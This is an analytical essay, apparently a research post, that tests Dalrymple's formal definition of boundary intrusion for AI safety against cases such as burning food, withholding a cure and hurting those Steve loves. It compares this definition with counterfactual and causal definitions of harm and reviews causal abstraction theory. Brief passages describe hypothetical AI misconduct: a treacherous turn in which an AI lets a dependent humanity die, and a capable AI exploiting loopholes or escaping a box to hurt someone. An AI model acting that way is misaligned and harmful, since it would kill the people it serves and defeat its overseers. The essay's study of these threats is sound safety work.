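An advertisement reaches the person it affects, but three other acts can harm someone without reaching them: destroying the food they live on, withholding a cure, and secretly hurting people they love. The first two were among the seven questions under *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”*. Dalrymple answered that destroying food is "almost surely not" an intrusion and that withholding a cure is "definitely not" one. The third came from a reader of the same post who doubted that boundaries could protect anyone from a clever enemy.

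### Burning the food

Dalrymple gave no argument for his verdict on food, and his definition seems to contradict it. Suppose an arsonist burns all the food within reach of a village, and two months later a villager has starved to death. The bounded model treats her as a living person and gives her a 0.999 chance of answering when a neighbour speaks to her. She doesn't answer, so the model loses about 10 bits. An augmented model with an arrow from the food supply to her responses predicts the silence and loses nothing. She would have answered without the fire, so the fire scores about 10 bits of intrusion, more than twice as much as walling in the owner of the house.

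The score rises long before anyone dies. Dalrymple counted the concrete as a probable intrusion because people can normally change where they are by walking. People can also normally get a meal by going to a kitchen or a shop. If the model counts getting a meal as something people do, and assigns a 0.95 probability to their succeeding, every failed attempt after the fire adds 4.3 bits to the score, the same as each failed attempt to reach the street.

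A modeller has to add something to get Dalrymple's verdict, and the simplest addition is to treat what a person swallows as an input. The bounded model can then predict that someone who eats nothing for two months will die, and the excess error disappears. But a model that includes the effects of hunger on the body could also include the effects of cyanide, and then poisoning someone's dinner would not count either.

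A time limit looks more promising, but to leave out lack of food, water and air, it would have to be shorter than a few minutes, and most poisons take longer than that to act. If only errors in the first week count, the fire scores little as long as we leave out the failed attempts to find a meal, because most people survive a week without food. But they survive only a few days without water and a few minutes without air. Dalrymple's remedy, a separate list of goals, includes water and air, which suggests that he does not expect boundaries to protect them.

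The rule that fits best is that an act intrudes only if it sends some influence into the person by a causal route that the model leaves out. Burning a granary, draining a well or pumping the air out of a room sends nothing into anybody, so none of these acts intrudes. But the concrete sends nothing into the owner of the house either. To count the concrete as an intrusion, the rule must also cover acts that stop people's actions from having their usual effects, and burning the food does that too. To separate the two cases, the modeller would have to protect walking to the next street but not fetching dinner, and Dalrymple offers no reason for treating them differently.

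Lakin suggested that property might solve the problem if membranes extend to what people own. The reader who had asked the seven questions replied that the food the villagers depended on belonged to a farmer. The arsonist would then violate the farmer's boundary, and the villagers would be protected only by luck. If the farmer burned his own harvest, the village would still starve, although nobody's boundary would have been crossed.

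### A short list of goals

Dalrymple concluded that an AI safety agenda needs "a handful of constructive goals" besides its prohibitions. He named clean water, sustenance and a breathable atmosphere. Lakin's *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* similarly lists clean water, clean air and "a tractably small set of other desiderata".

A machine that does nothing obeys a rule against intrusion, but it doesn't help meet a goal of this kind, such as everyone in the village having enough to eat. A goal also needs no baseline, because we can check whether everyone has enough to eat without knowing whether a fire or a drought emptied the granary. The list therefore handles starvation much better than any of the repairs above.

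A standing goal of providing food and water also helps with a harder case, from *Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis*. An AI system automates the whole economy, waits until people have forgotten how to run it, then stops maintaining the machines and watches the people die. The post calls this an "evil treacherous turn" that respects everyone's boundaries. If the baseline is doing nothing, stopping work scores zero because it matches the baseline. One reply was that an AI system that had promised to support people would be stealing from them if it broke the promise, but a careful AI system would avoid making promises. The standing goal forbids the plan whether or not anyone made a promise.

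It is hard to decide what else belongs on the list. People with type 1 diabetes need insulin as much as they need water, and in a northern winter everyone needs heating. Each addition requires a judgement about what is good for people, which the project was meant to avoid. These judgements at least apply to nearly everyone, so a system would not have to discover what each person wants. It could also respect a hunger strike, as long as its goal is to make food available rather than to make people eat it.

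### The cure that stays in the cupboard

Dalrymple reaches the second verdict because "omission of beneficial actions is not a counterfactual impact". If the baseline is doing nothing and the owner of the cure does nothing, the formula for intrusion subtracts a number from itself and gives zero.

A reader asked whether Dalrymple was sure of this even if the disease was about to violate the boundary and the cure would prevent it. Suppose the disease is a virus that will soon cause 5 bits of excess error. Giving the cure then scores −5, like the rescue of a drowning swimmer, and withholding it scores zero. A system told only to avoid positive scores may therefore withhold the cure, while one told to minimize the total excess error has to give it.

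Dalrymple seems to have wanted both kinds of system at different times. In 2023 he expected that defending people's boundaries would protect them from pandemics. A machine that is always allowed to withhold a vaccine could hardly do that. The two positions are compatible if "definitely not" means only that the owner of the cure has not intruded, and some other part of the plan makes the system act as a defender. He did not spell this out in his answer.

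The score also depends on how the owner withholds the cure. Someone who already has it and does nothing scores zero. If they instead buy the last dose from a pharmacy minutes before the patient arrives, the formula gives a positive score, because they have acted and the patient would have recovered without the purchase. The owner ends up keeping the cure in both cases.

Causal models don't exclude omissions either. Beckers and colleagues use the standard definition of actual causation, which allows a failure to act to be a cause, such as not watering a neighbour's plants after promising to. In their framework, the owner who does nothing can be a cause of the patient's death, so Dalrymple's "definitely" reflects his choice of baseline.

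### Hurting Steve through others

The third case, from a reader, involves a man named Steve, whose membrane a powerful AI system protects, and Bob, who wants to hurt him. Bob knew Steve before the system existed, so he remembers what kinds of minds Steve would care about and needs no information from inside the membrane. He creates such minds and makes them suffer, without making threats or ever telling Steve. Steve's perceptions, beliefs and actions don't change, so infiltration and excess error are both zero.

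Dalrymple's definition could still forbid what Bob does if it also protected the minds he creates. Hurting them would often breach their boundaries, just as attacking Steve's daughter would breach hers. The case is therefore a stronger objection to a system that protects only a fixed list of people. But even a system that stopped Bob would do so to protect his victims. To explain why Bob has also wronged Steve, we have to mention what Steve cares about.

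Some philosophers would deny that Steve is harmed at all as long as he never finds out. Even if he were told, what happened would not count as an intrusion, because the news would reach him through his eyes and ears, and a good model of a person predicts that he will grieve.

Another reader thought that killing someone's family was an easy way to harm that person without piercing their membrane, unless the membrane partly extends over whatever they care about. That would cover Steve's case, but his membrane would then be defined by his preferences. Someone else suggested that a family, a friendship or a company has its own membrane, so an attack on a daughter also breaches the family's membrane. This avoids relying on preferences, but it doesn't cover the minds Bob creates, because Steve has never met them. It also needs an exception for groups that break up without anything going wrong,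 as friendships often do.

The source of the Steve case argues that patching such holes would not help much, because a clever AI system that wants to hurt Steve can find holes that no human would think of, just as it might escape from a box whose designers had sealed every gap they knew about. It recommends building AI systems that do not want to hurt Steve in the first place, by giving people a meaningful say in the preferences a system adopts about them. The argument applies only to very capable systems that already want to hurt someone, and the source accepts that membranes might still be useful against lesser dangers.

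### Too easy to evade or too hard to obey

The sceptic who doubted that any definition could avoid both faults also claimed in the same comment that no reasonably precise definition could both be useful and come close to guaranteeing safety. The sceptic suspected that this was why Lakin's post discussed membranes only in the abstract.

A later commenter tried to state the suspicion mathematically. They conjectured that a property of the membrane picked at random, without referring to what is inside, will very probably be either too weak to stop an adversary from damaging the inside or so strict that enforcing it does the damage. The commenter called this a counting argument and admitted that such arguments had recently been criticized. Even if someone proved the conjecture, it would apply only to randomly chosen properties, so a deliberately chosen one might still work.

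Dalrymple's definition is a better test, because he chose it carefully and it is fairly precise. It fails in both ways. With few variables it can miss starvation, and with a generous list of what people can normally do it covers the council that closes a footbridge. These failures don't prove that every definition must fail, but they support the sceptic more than the conjecture does.

One of Lakin's two replies was to stop treating piercing as "a necessarily objective phenomenon" and instead ask who should do what to prevent a bad outcome if we decide to call it a piercing. This is a sensible way to assign responsibility, but it removes Critch's main reason for starting with boundaries, which was that different observers could measure the same thing.

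The other reply was that the aim had only ever been minimal safety. In *«Boundaries» for formalizing an MVP morality*, Lakin described Dalrymple's hope as a minimal morality for the first AI systems. (MVP stands for "minimum viable product", a first version with just enough in it to be usable.) Dalrymple endorsed the post. This reply handles the Steve case reasonably well, since Steve stays alive and in control of his own mind, and Lakin promised nothing about the world outside. It doesn't handle starvation, because Lakin also wrote that someone whose physical boundary stays intact doesn't die, and the villagers die with theirs intact. Minimal safety has to include food, so it needs the list of goals as well.

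### Harm as a worse outcome

Other researchers start from what happens to the victim instead of from a boundary. Richens and colleagues, in *Counterfactual Harm*, formalise what they describe as the most widely accepted philosophical definition, that an act harms people if they would have been better off without it. Leaving out background conditions, the formula is:

h(a, y) = Σ P( Y<sub>ā</sub> = y* | a, y ) × max{ 0, U(ā, y*) − U(a, y) }

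Here a is the act, y is what followed, ā is the default action we compare the act with, y* is an outcome the default might have had, and U is the affected person's utility. We first infer what we can about the person from what happened, then work out what the default action would have led to for that same person. If that outcome is better for them, the difference in utility counts as harm. Otherwise, the harm counts as zero. We then average over what we remain unsure of. Swapping the two utilities gives the benefit.

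The middle step explains why only the second of the two treatments does harm, although both have an 80% survival rate. Patients die after Treatment 1 only if they are resistant to the drug and unable to fight off the disease, which is true of 0.4 × 0.5, or 20%, of patients. They would all have died without treatment too, so the harm is zero. Treatment 2 kills the 20% of patients who are allergic to it. Half of them would have recovered without treatment, so its harm is 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.1.

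Richens and colleagues then multiply harm by a number λ, which expresses how strongly a decision-maker wants to avoid causing harm, and subtract the result from utility. With any λ above zero, the decision-maker prefers Treatment 1. If only Treatment 2 is available, its value is 0.8 − 0.1λ, compared with 0.5 for no treatment. A doctor whose λ is above 3 would therefore leave everyone untreated, although an extra 30% of all patients would die.

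In a model fitted to trials of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, Richens and colleagues found that a slightly lower dose than the most effective one reduced expected harm by 90% and gave up only 2% of the improvement in symptoms. They also proved, under mild assumptions, that a system cannot reliably avoid harm by scoring outcomes alone. For any such score, some change in circumstances will lead the system to choose a needlessly harmful action, even if its designers retrain it.

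### A cause, a better alternative and a default

Beckers and colleagues define harm by two conditions:

1. The outcome is worse for the person than a default utility.
2. The act, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

They use Halpern's modified definition of actual causation, which lets us hold other facts fixed while we change the act. For "strict harm" they also require that the alternative would not really have led to something worse.

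In one of their examples, a self-driving car finds a stationary car ahead. Its standard procedure gives the driver, Bob, 10 seconds to react, but it would hit the other car in 8, so it steers into the safety fence and injures him. Being uninjured has a utility of 1, the injury from the fence 0.5, and the worse injury from a collision 0. If we remove the swerve but hold fixed that the cars never collided, Bob is uninjured. The swerve therefore harmed him if the default is being uninjured. It did not strictly harm him, because without it the cars would have collided and his injury would have been worse.

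Bob claims he could have steered around the other car if the system had alerted him. If we add the alert to the model as an alternative, and Bob is right about his driving, the swerve strictly harmed him. The swerve is harmless under the formula of Richens and colleagues when it is compared with doing nothing.

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) turned this into a measure in *Quantifying Harm*. They measure harm by how far the outcome falls below the default or the better alternative, whichever is lower. They also rescored the two treatments. Treatment 2 causes every death that follows it, so it harms 20% of patients. Of the 20% who die after Treatment 1, four-fifths would have survived with Treatment 2, so Treatment 1 harms 16%. They object that if the default is no treatment, a hospital that treats nobody harms nobody. Their own method takes being cured as the default, so such a hospital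 would harm the 46% of patients who die but would have survived with at least one of the treatments.

Richens and colleagues replied that this compares each patient's treatment with the best one for that patient, which a doctor usually can't know. If a drug works less well than another on some people, we normally call it less effective, not harmful. They also gave a case in which the definition from Beckers and colleagues counts too many people as causing harm. A soldier is drowning in a river watched by two enemy marksmen. The first will shoot him if his officer attempts a rescue, and the second will shoot him if the officer does not. The officer stays on the bank and the second marksman kills the soldier. If we imagine a rescue but hold fixed that the first marksman never fired, the soldier lives. By this definition the officer has therefore harmed him, although the soldier was certain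 to be shot whatever the officer did.

*Quantifying Harm* later allows the default to be a range, so that a birthday present worth $15 to $20 neither harms nor benefits a child who expected a present of about that value. Beckers and colleagues also allow small probabilities to be weighted above or below their actual value, because people ignore the risk of driving but not an equal risk from a poisonous gas. Their measure for whole populations adds a penalty when a policy harms one identifiable group much more than everyone else.

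Beckers and colleagues connect their work to a dispute about personalised medicine. Dawid and Senn defend the usual rule of treating patients whenever treatment raises the average survival rate. Mueller and Pearl want to give more weight to the deaths a treatment causes than to the deaths it prevents. Beckers and colleagues point out that this weighting again makes not treating patients the default.

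### The cases side by side

The table applies both definitions of harm to the cases discussed so far. Utility means how well someone's life goes in practice. Counterfactual harm, from Richens and colleagues, uses doing nothing as its default action. Causal harm, from Beckers and colleagues, uses as its default an ordinary decent life in which a person is healthy, fed and fairly treated.

| Case | Intrusion (Dalrymple) | Counterfactual harm | Causal harm |
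|---|---|---|---|
| A distracting remark | probably not | slight | no |
| A deafening airhorn | yes | yes | yes |
| Concrete around the house | probably | yes | yes |
| A second layer of concrete | no | no | only jointly with the first |
| Two jailers at once | neither | neither | only jointly |
| Locking in a man who wants to stay | yes, if we test interventions | no | no |
| A drug that forces a harmless belief | yes | no | no |
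| Infecting someone with a virus | yes | yes | yes |
| Free food | probably not | no | no |
| A gold brick that breaks an arm | yes | no, if the gold outweighs the arm | no, if the gold outweighs the arm |
| Successful surgery | yes | no | no |
| A bad trade after someone else's advertisement | no | yes | yes |
| A bad trade after one's own advertisement | maybe | yes | yes |
| Burning the food | his verdict is no, but his formula can give yes | yes | yes |
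| Keeping back a cure | no | no | yes |
| Secretly hurting those Steve loves | no | only if his utility includes their fate | only if his utility includes their fate |

The outcome-based definitions are better at identifying damage to someone's welfare. They count the fire and both bad trades as harm, but not the surgery. However, they both miss acts that override someone without making their life go worse, such as giving them the harmless drug or locking in Locke's man, who never tries the door. We could give unused freedom a utility of its own, but then we would have to decide how much it is worth. This pattern fits Cullity's view that concern for welfare and respect for people's self-expression are separate foundations of morality.

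What counts as harm depends as much on the utilities as on the defaults. The bad trades count as harm because the utilities in the table measure how the buyer's life goes. If they measured the buyer's wishes at the moment of sale, the trades would look like benefits.

Changing the defaults changes many of the answers, most clearly for the withheld cure. Richens and colleagues discuss a doctor who ought to give a patient Treatment 1 but gives nothing, and the patient dies. The default is Treatment 1, which would have saved the patient with probability 0.6, so the harm is 0.6. For a passing stranger with no duty of care, the default is no treatment and the harm is zero, even though the patient, the disease and the death are the same.

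Richens and colleagues also reject the idea that the default is whatever people expect of the agent. If a doctor follows the guidelines and gives Treatment 2 to a patient who turns out to be allergic, the doctor has taken the expected action. Comparing that action with itself would give zero harm, so they go back to no treatment as the default. They say they have no general method for choosing the default. They consider it an advantage that the user can choose, since people usually ask about harm without stating the comparison.

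Beckers and colleagues also give no general rule for choosing the default, and consider it a strength of their approach that people who disagree about euthanasia can express this as a disagreement about the default. For the two treatments, they make being cured the default, because effective treatments exist. In another example from *Quantifying Harm*, five patients need organs and a healthy man named Billy walks past the hospital. Here the default is everyone's current state of health, so taking Billy's organs harms him, and letting the five die harms nobody. Each default seems right in its own example, but the theory doesn't determine which one applies to the owner of the cure, who has harmed the dying patient under the first default but not under the second.

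### Whether boundaries can supply the default

Lakin noticed the gap in the work of Richens and colleagues and suggested in a forum comment that boundaries could fill it. The proposal assumes that it is unworkable to rely on forcing people to do things they haven't agreed to. Nobody else can control your actions or observe your experience, so by default everyone should mind their own business, which Lakin calls individual sovereignty. People can then add a limited number of agreements, and Lakin thought that sovereignty and agreements together might settle every moral default.

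This handles the standard examples. A doctor who fails to treat a heart attack harms the patient, but a mule farmer does not, because only the doctor has agreed to treat patients. Where the law requires passers-by to rescue people, Lakin counts everyone who lives there as having agreed to that law. Under the proposal, Billy may also keep his organs, because they are inside his boundary and he has not promised them to anyone.

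The weakest part is the premise that we cannot control each other. People often force one another to do things, as the jailers did, and a very capable AI system might do so easily. If sovereignty rests on this premise, it gives the least protection against the agents that most worried Lakin and Dalrymple. Sovereignty could rest instead on the idea that we ought not to control each other, but that is a moral principle, and it was not derived from boundaries.

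Dalrymple's definition also risks becoming circular. It needs a baseline to determine which acts breach a boundary, so we cannot use those breaches to find the baseline. Critch's division of the world into four parts needs no baseline, and Lakin said that Markov blankets could formalise the idea. But a blanket only shows where one person ends, not who owns the farmer's wheat, and the villagers' lives depend on what he may do with it.

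Agreements also pose a problem. If living somewhere counts as agreeing to its laws, then a citizen of a dictatorship has agreed to whatever the dictator decrees. If only real agreements count, we have to record who consented to what, which a model built purely for prediction doesn't need to do. Either way, the result depends mostly on consent, much as the sceptic in the earlier thread predicted.

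Another commenter pointed out that philosophers have debated very similar ideas since Robert Nozick's work in the 1970s, and urged enthusiasts for boundaries to read those philosophers before starting from scratch. Nozick's libertarian theory also starts from the premise that no one may use another person without their consent. It has the same difficulty with the withheld cure, because if people owe each other only non-interference, they are allowed to let each other die.

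## Whether causal abstraction theory can support the definition

Dalrymple's definition depends on how much worse an abstraction predicts after an act, but he did not say how to measure this. Since 2017, a small mathematical literature has defined when one causal model is an abstraction of another, and how to measure the error when it is only approximately one. Researchers developed these definitions mostly for use in science and for explaining what happens inside neural networks, so the definitions may not suit a theory of intrusion.

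### From exact transformations to constructive abstraction

Later work starts from a definition that Rubenstein and colleagues published in 2017. It uses a map τ (tau) that translates each state of the concrete model into a state of the simple one, and a map ω (omega) that does the same for interventions. The simple model is an "exact transformation" of the concrete model if

τ( Pᵢ ) = Q<sub>ω(i)</sub> for every allowed intervention i

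Pᵢ gives the probability of each concrete state after intervention i, and Q<sub>ω(i)</sub> gives the probability of each simple state after the translated intervention. To calculate τ(Pᵢ), we add up the probabilities of all concrete states that translate to the same simple state. Intervening and then translating must give the same result as translating and then intervening.

*Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) illustrates this with an election. There are 99 voters in three groups of 33, and a campaign can run either, both or neither of two advertisements. Members of a group respond to the advertisements in the same way. The simple model records only each group's total and who won. It is an exact transformation if the only allowed interventions are running or withholding advertisements. Forcing the third voter to vote yes has no clear counterpart among interventions on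 the group totals, so the allowed interventions must exclude it.

Beckers and Halpern found the definition too permissive. For example, it allows a model of a toaster and an unrelated model of a sleeping cat to count as abstractions of each other. Suppose each model has fixed starting conditions, so that it can end up in only one state, and no interventions are allowed. If every state of the toaster is translated into the cat's actual state, and every state of the cat into the toaster's actual state, the equation holds in both directions.

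Another of their examples has two variables, which we can call the lamp and the belief. In one model the belief copies the lamp, and in the other the two are unrelated. Suppose the only interventions allowed are switching the lamp on or off in the first model, and setting the lamp and the belief to the same value in the second. Each model then again counts as an abstraction of the other. If the allowed interventions are badly chosen, the theory cannot distinguish someone who sees the lamp from someone whose belief another person controls.

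Beckers and Halpern therefore tightened the definition in stages. They required the equation to hold for every probability distribution over background conditions. They also calculated ω from τ instead of letting the modeller choose it, and required every simple state to be the translation of some concrete state. Their strictest version, constructive abstraction, divides the concrete variables into separate groups, one for each simple variable, plus a group of leftover variables that the simple model leaves out. In a constructive abstraction of a person, the neurons that determine "believes the lamp is on" could not also determine "is hungry". Beckers and Halpern expect this version to be the most useful in practice.

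### Measuring how far off an abstraction is

Almost no scientific model is an exact abstraction. The ideal gas law, for example, is slightly wrong about every real gas. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* therefore measures the error by the worst case:

error = min<sub>matchings</sub> max<sub>i, u</sub> d( τ(M(u, i)), m(u′, ω(i)) )

M is the concrete model, m is the simple one, u is a set of background conditions, and d is the distance between two simple states. We match each u with background conditions u′ in the simple model. The error is the largest gap that any allowed intervention can produce, and we choose the matching that makes this error smallest. When the background conditions have probabilities, we average the gap over them but still take the worst intervention. A variant for people who don't mind small gaps measures only how likely a serious one is.

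The modeller chooses the distance d. In one example from the paper, a researcher uninterested in gender gives it a weight of zero, so wrong predictions about gender add nothing to the error. Similarly, a modeller who gave no weight to beliefs would never detect the drug that makes someone believe a lamp is on.

The worst case can be far too pessimistic. Someone could set a room to 70°F by superheating one corner and freezing the rest, but turning up a thermostat doesn't do this. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* therefore also lets the modeller assign a probability to each concrete way of carrying out a simple intervention. The error for each simple intervention is then an average over those ways, and the overall error is the largest of these averages.

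In the lamp example, let the distance be 1 if two states disagree about the belief and 0 otherwise. The simple model ignores the drug, so switching the lamp off translates to the same intervention with or without an injection. The worst-case error is 0.9, because a drugged person always believes the lamp is on, while the simple model gives that belief a probability of only 0.1 when the lamp is off. If one in a thousand people who switch the lamp off also inject the person, the averaged error is 0.0009, and if all of them do, it is 0.9. Unlike infiltration, this average doesn't fall to zero when everyone is drugged, because the simple model stays fixed, but it again makes rare intrusions look negligible.

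### A score for a single act

The worst-case and average errors both describe a pair of models over a whole set of interventions, so neither changes between the day before an injection and the day after. A definition of intrusion needs a local version of the error, one that can score a single act.

*Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* contains a useful building block, the error for one intervention under one set of circumstances. We can use it to construct a score for an act a:

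local error(a) = Σⱼ q(j) × D( τ( P<sub>a, j</sub> ), Q<sub>s(a), j</sub> )

intrusion(a) = local error(a) − local error(baseline)

The j's are test interventions, such as switching the lamp on or off after the act, and q(j) is the weight of each test. P<sub>a, j</sub> describes the concrete model's outcome after the act and the test. We also apply the test to the simple model, but its only input from the act is s(a), the change in what the person perceives. D measures the gap between two probability distributions. We can use the Kullback–Leibler divergence for D, as Critch did for description error.

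Suppose the person does not notice the injection, so s(a) is no change. With equal weights on the two positions of the switch, the injection scores 1.74 bits, as it does under Dalrymple's measure when we include interventions. An undrugged person scores zero, because the simple model gives the right probabilities for them, including the probability of a mistake.

This version does not need an augmented model, so it can detect the concussion that Dalrymple's subtraction missed. The local error after the explosion is 0.74 bits.

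But without the subtraction, errors from crude variables such as total cholesterol count toward the score again, and the score does not distinguish help from harm. The modeller still has to choose the baseline, the translation, the tests and their weights. Most of the tests would also be hypothetical, because nobody can put the same person through the same explosion repeatedly with the lamp in different positions.

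### Acts that do not translate

For the local error, the simple model is given only an act's effect on the senses. To translate an intervention, Beckers and Halpern instead translate every concrete state compatible with it. If the result is exactly the set of simple states in which certain variables have certain values, the intervention translates to setting those variables to those values. Otherwise it has no translation, and the theory excludes it from the start.

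This rule excludes some typical injuries. Suppose ten groups of cells in the ear respond to sound, and the simple variable "loudness" counts how many are firing. A blast permanently silences four of them, so loudness can now only range from 0 to 6. An intervention on the simple model can fix loudness at one value or leave it free to range from 0 to 10, but cannot cap it at 6. Like forcing one voter to vote yes, the blast therefore has no translation. The simple model makes no prediction about the blast, so there is no abstraction error to measure.

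The rule translates some other acts as no intervention. *Abstracting Causal Models* describes an object with a velocity, a height and a mass, and a simpler model that records only its kinetic and potential energy. If someone changes only the mass, any combination of energies is still possible with a suitable velocity and height. The rule therefore treats the change as no intervention, even though it changes the object's energies. Beckers and Halpern repair the abstraction by disallowing interventions on mass alone.

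An injected drug raises the same problem. If the simple model leaves out blood chemistry, injecting the drug translates as doing nothing, because the person could still be in any state of the simple model. A constructive abstraction then requires the injection to have no effect on anything in that model. But the drug affects belief, so the model is not a constructive abstraction of anyone, including people who will never receive the drug. We could disallow injections, as Beckers and Halpern disallowed changes in mass, and use one of their weaker definitions. The theory would then not cover people who had been injected, so an injection could not count against the model.

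Dalrymple wants a model that is right about a person until someone's act makes it wrong. Causal abstraction theory instead classifies a model as right or wrong over a fixed list of interventions. One way to reconcile them is to use a short list of ordinary interventions to decide whether the model is right, then use the local error to score acts not on the list. The theory permits this, but it doesn't determine which interventions are ordinary.

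Even a model that passes these tests may predict badly. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) asks whether a model correctly predicts the effects of interventions on whatever it represents, rather than whether it is an abstraction of another model. In one example, a transformation that satisfies Beckers and Halpern's definition makes a valid model invalid. In another, a transformation that does not satisfy the definition produces a valid model. Dalrymple's definition is about prediction, so the formal test for an abstraction may not be quite what he needs.

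### Where the operating conditions come from

The closest counterpart to Dalrymple's operating conditions is the "abstraction context" in *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions*, a set of environments and interventions that the modeller has to supply. An environment here is a probability distribution over the background factors that the model does not explain. For a model of a person, these factors might include the weather, what the person ate and how well they slept.

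Exact transformations have to hold in only one environment, while Beckers and Halpern's uniform transformations have to hold in all of them. An abstraction context can require a transformation to hold in several environments but not all. A model of a person could then be sound without predicting how people behave at the bottom of the sea.

The paper offers one way to construct the set of environments. Its method learns a translation from data collected in a single environment for each model. It considers every environment within a chosen distance of the observed ones and minimises the worst error among them, averaged over interventions. The paper also gives mathematical results for choosing the distance, based on how far a finite sample might be from the environment that produced it.

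Those results address uncertainty about the data, not what is acceptable for a human being. If the data come from prisoners, the set is centred on prison life, and an ordinary street may lie outside it. Distance is also a poor guide to danger. A tent in the snow is much safer than a bedroom with a little carbon monoxide in the air, but by most measures the tent is further from a normal bedroom.

### Interventions that look alike from above

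Many different physical events in a person count as "hears a warning". Strict definitions of abstraction allow this grouping only if the events all have the same effects on the rest of the simple model. Xia and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, call this requirement the "abstract invariance condition" and point out that it is hard to verify and often false. The total-cholesterol example violates it. Xia and Bareinboim wanted a theory that still works when a summary loses relevant information.

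Their main example concerns insurance. Two companies offer three plans. Plans 1 and 2 are cheap, and plan 3 is expensive. Insurers approve 90% of claims under plans 1 and 3, but only 10% under plan 2. A data scientist records only whether a plan is cheap or expensive, so "give someone a cheap plan" could mean giving them plan 1 or plan 2.

Xia and Bareinboim interpret this intervention as a lottery between the two plans, weighted by how often each company offers them. Plan 1 makes up 80% of the first company's cheap plans, so a claim succeeds with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.74. The second company's proportions are reversed, so the probability is 0.26. Xia and Bareinboim prove that, with this interpretation, one can always construct a simple model that agrees with the concrete one, however much information the summary loses.

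But the simple model may need arrows that the concrete model lacks. In the concrete model, the company affects a claim only through the plan. In the simple model, the company still helps predict the claim once we know that the plan is cheap, because it indicates which cheap plan the customer probably has. The simple model therefore needs a direct arrow from the company to the claim. Xia and Bareinboim give rules for adding such arrows, and prove that the resulting diagram captures exactly the constraints that hold between the simple variables.

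This is a serious problem for Dalrymple's definition, which treats the need for an arrow across the boundary as evidence of intrusion. Suppose a neighbour and a stranger each shout "fire" equally often. The listener believes a clear shout with probability 0.9 and a muffled one with probability 0.1. The neighbour's shouts are clear 80% of the time and the stranger's 20% of the time. The simple model records only "hears a warning", not whether the shout was clear or muffled.

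The listener believes the neighbour with probability 0.74 and the stranger with probability 0.26, while the bounded model predicts 0.5 for both. An augmented model with an arrow from the speaker to the belief predicts both probabilities correctly, so the bounded model's excess error is 0.17 bits per warning. Each shouted warning therefore scores as a small intrusion compared with silence, although it reached the listener entirely through the ears.

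The false alarm disappears if we divide the perception into clear and muffled warnings, but the same problem can arise with any other detail the model leaves out. To avoid all such errors, the model's description of perception would have to include everything that affects what the person does next, which would remove much of the advantage of using a summary. Critch's measure avoids this problem because it uses the full physical state.

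Like refitting, treating an intervention as a lottery builds common practices into the model. If most people who fall unconscious do so because someone drugged them, then "unconscious" will mostly mean "drugged" in the model. Xia and Bareinboim acknowledge other ways to choose the odds.

A usable model may have to contain some error. *Reproducing Fine-Grained Intervention Effects in High-Level Urban Air Quality Models* (2026) fixes the translation before constructing the simple model, then accepts an approximate match. It describes some abstraction error as unavoidable because the chemistry is non-linear and a coarser description discards variation. A model of a person would surely have some error too. A rise above the usual error might still be informative, but the false fire alarms show that it can have a harmless cause.

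### Too many translations

So far, the modeller has chosen one translation from bodies to simple states. Other translations may work equally well, which can make an abstraction too easy to find. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) studies how much freedom there is in choosing translations for neural networks.

Researchers often use interchange interventions to test whether a network implements a particular algorithm. They run the network on two inputs, copy part of its internal state from one run into the other, and check whether the output changes as it would under the algorithm. To decide which part to copy, they first redescribe the internal state with a reversible function called an alignment map. Causal abstraction theory does not limit how complicated this map can be.

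Sutter and colleagues prove that, for interventions of this kind, a suitable map exists between any network and any algorithm that meet five conditions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as sentences are.
2. Every layer of the network keeps enough information to identify the input.
3. Every layer has some state that would lead to each possible output.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
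5. The network gives the right answers to the task.

The result depends mainly on the second and third conditions. If the input can still be identified from a layer's state, a sufficiently complicated map can calculate from that state whatever the algorithm would have calculated from the input. If each output can be produced by some state of the layer, the map can also send each intervention to a state that produces the required output. Sutter and colleagues describe this as extreme overfitting, because the map relies on complete knowledge of the network.

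They also found such maps in practice. In one task, a language model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and has to name the recipient, Juana. With a complicated map, networks with random, untrained weights matched the proposed algorithm on essentially all interventions, although they could not do the task. In a simpler task about whether pairs of objects were equal, untrained networks matched on over 80% of interventions.

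The same freedom could hide an intrusion on a person. The lamp drug doesn't affect the optic nerve, so someone accused of using it could propose translating the nerve's state as the person's "belief". Under that translation, the drug changes no beliefs. The error would reappear if the model also predicted what the person says, because they would say that the lamp is on. Sutter and colleagues likewise fix the translation of inputs and outputs. A definition of intrusion could do the same for a person's senses and observable behaviour, but it would protect their inner states much less.

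A common restriction is to allow only linear maps, which rotate or reflect the space of internal states without bending it. In the mango task, linear maps' success followed the network's own ability much more closely than complicated maps' success did. Sutter and colleagues cannot formally justify preferring linear maps, though they say this result makes it tempting. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, so they may learn part of the task themselves.

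*Parasite Features* (2026) shows that even linear maps can link causally unrelated features so that they imitate the proposed variable. In one case, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. More flexible maps make such false pathways easier to find, but stricter ones miss representations that really are complicated. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) adds that deciding which maps to allow affects which operations on the concrete system count as evidence, and vice versa.

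Testing a map on new cases is another safeguard. When Sutter and colleagues trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another, it failed. But in their other experiments, complicated maps worked on inputs not used in training, and it is not yet clear why. For a model of a person, the most useful precaution is probably to choose the map before the act and keep it afterwards. That would prevent someone from choosing a new map to excuse what they did, although two honest modellers could still start with different maps.

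*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that two models can agree exactly under corresponding interventions without revealing which part of the concrete model represents each simple variable. Constructive abstraction supplies that information by assigning each simple variable its own group of concrete variables, but *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that there can be several alignments between the same two models. To say that an injury damaged someone's beliefs rather than their hearing, we need to know which neurons belong to which.

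### Learning the simple model from data

Researchers usually have to propose a simple model before they can test it. In *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026) try to learn one from detailed measurements alone. Most earlier methods needed data about both the detailed and the simple level, or assumed that someone already knew which outcome the simple model should explain.

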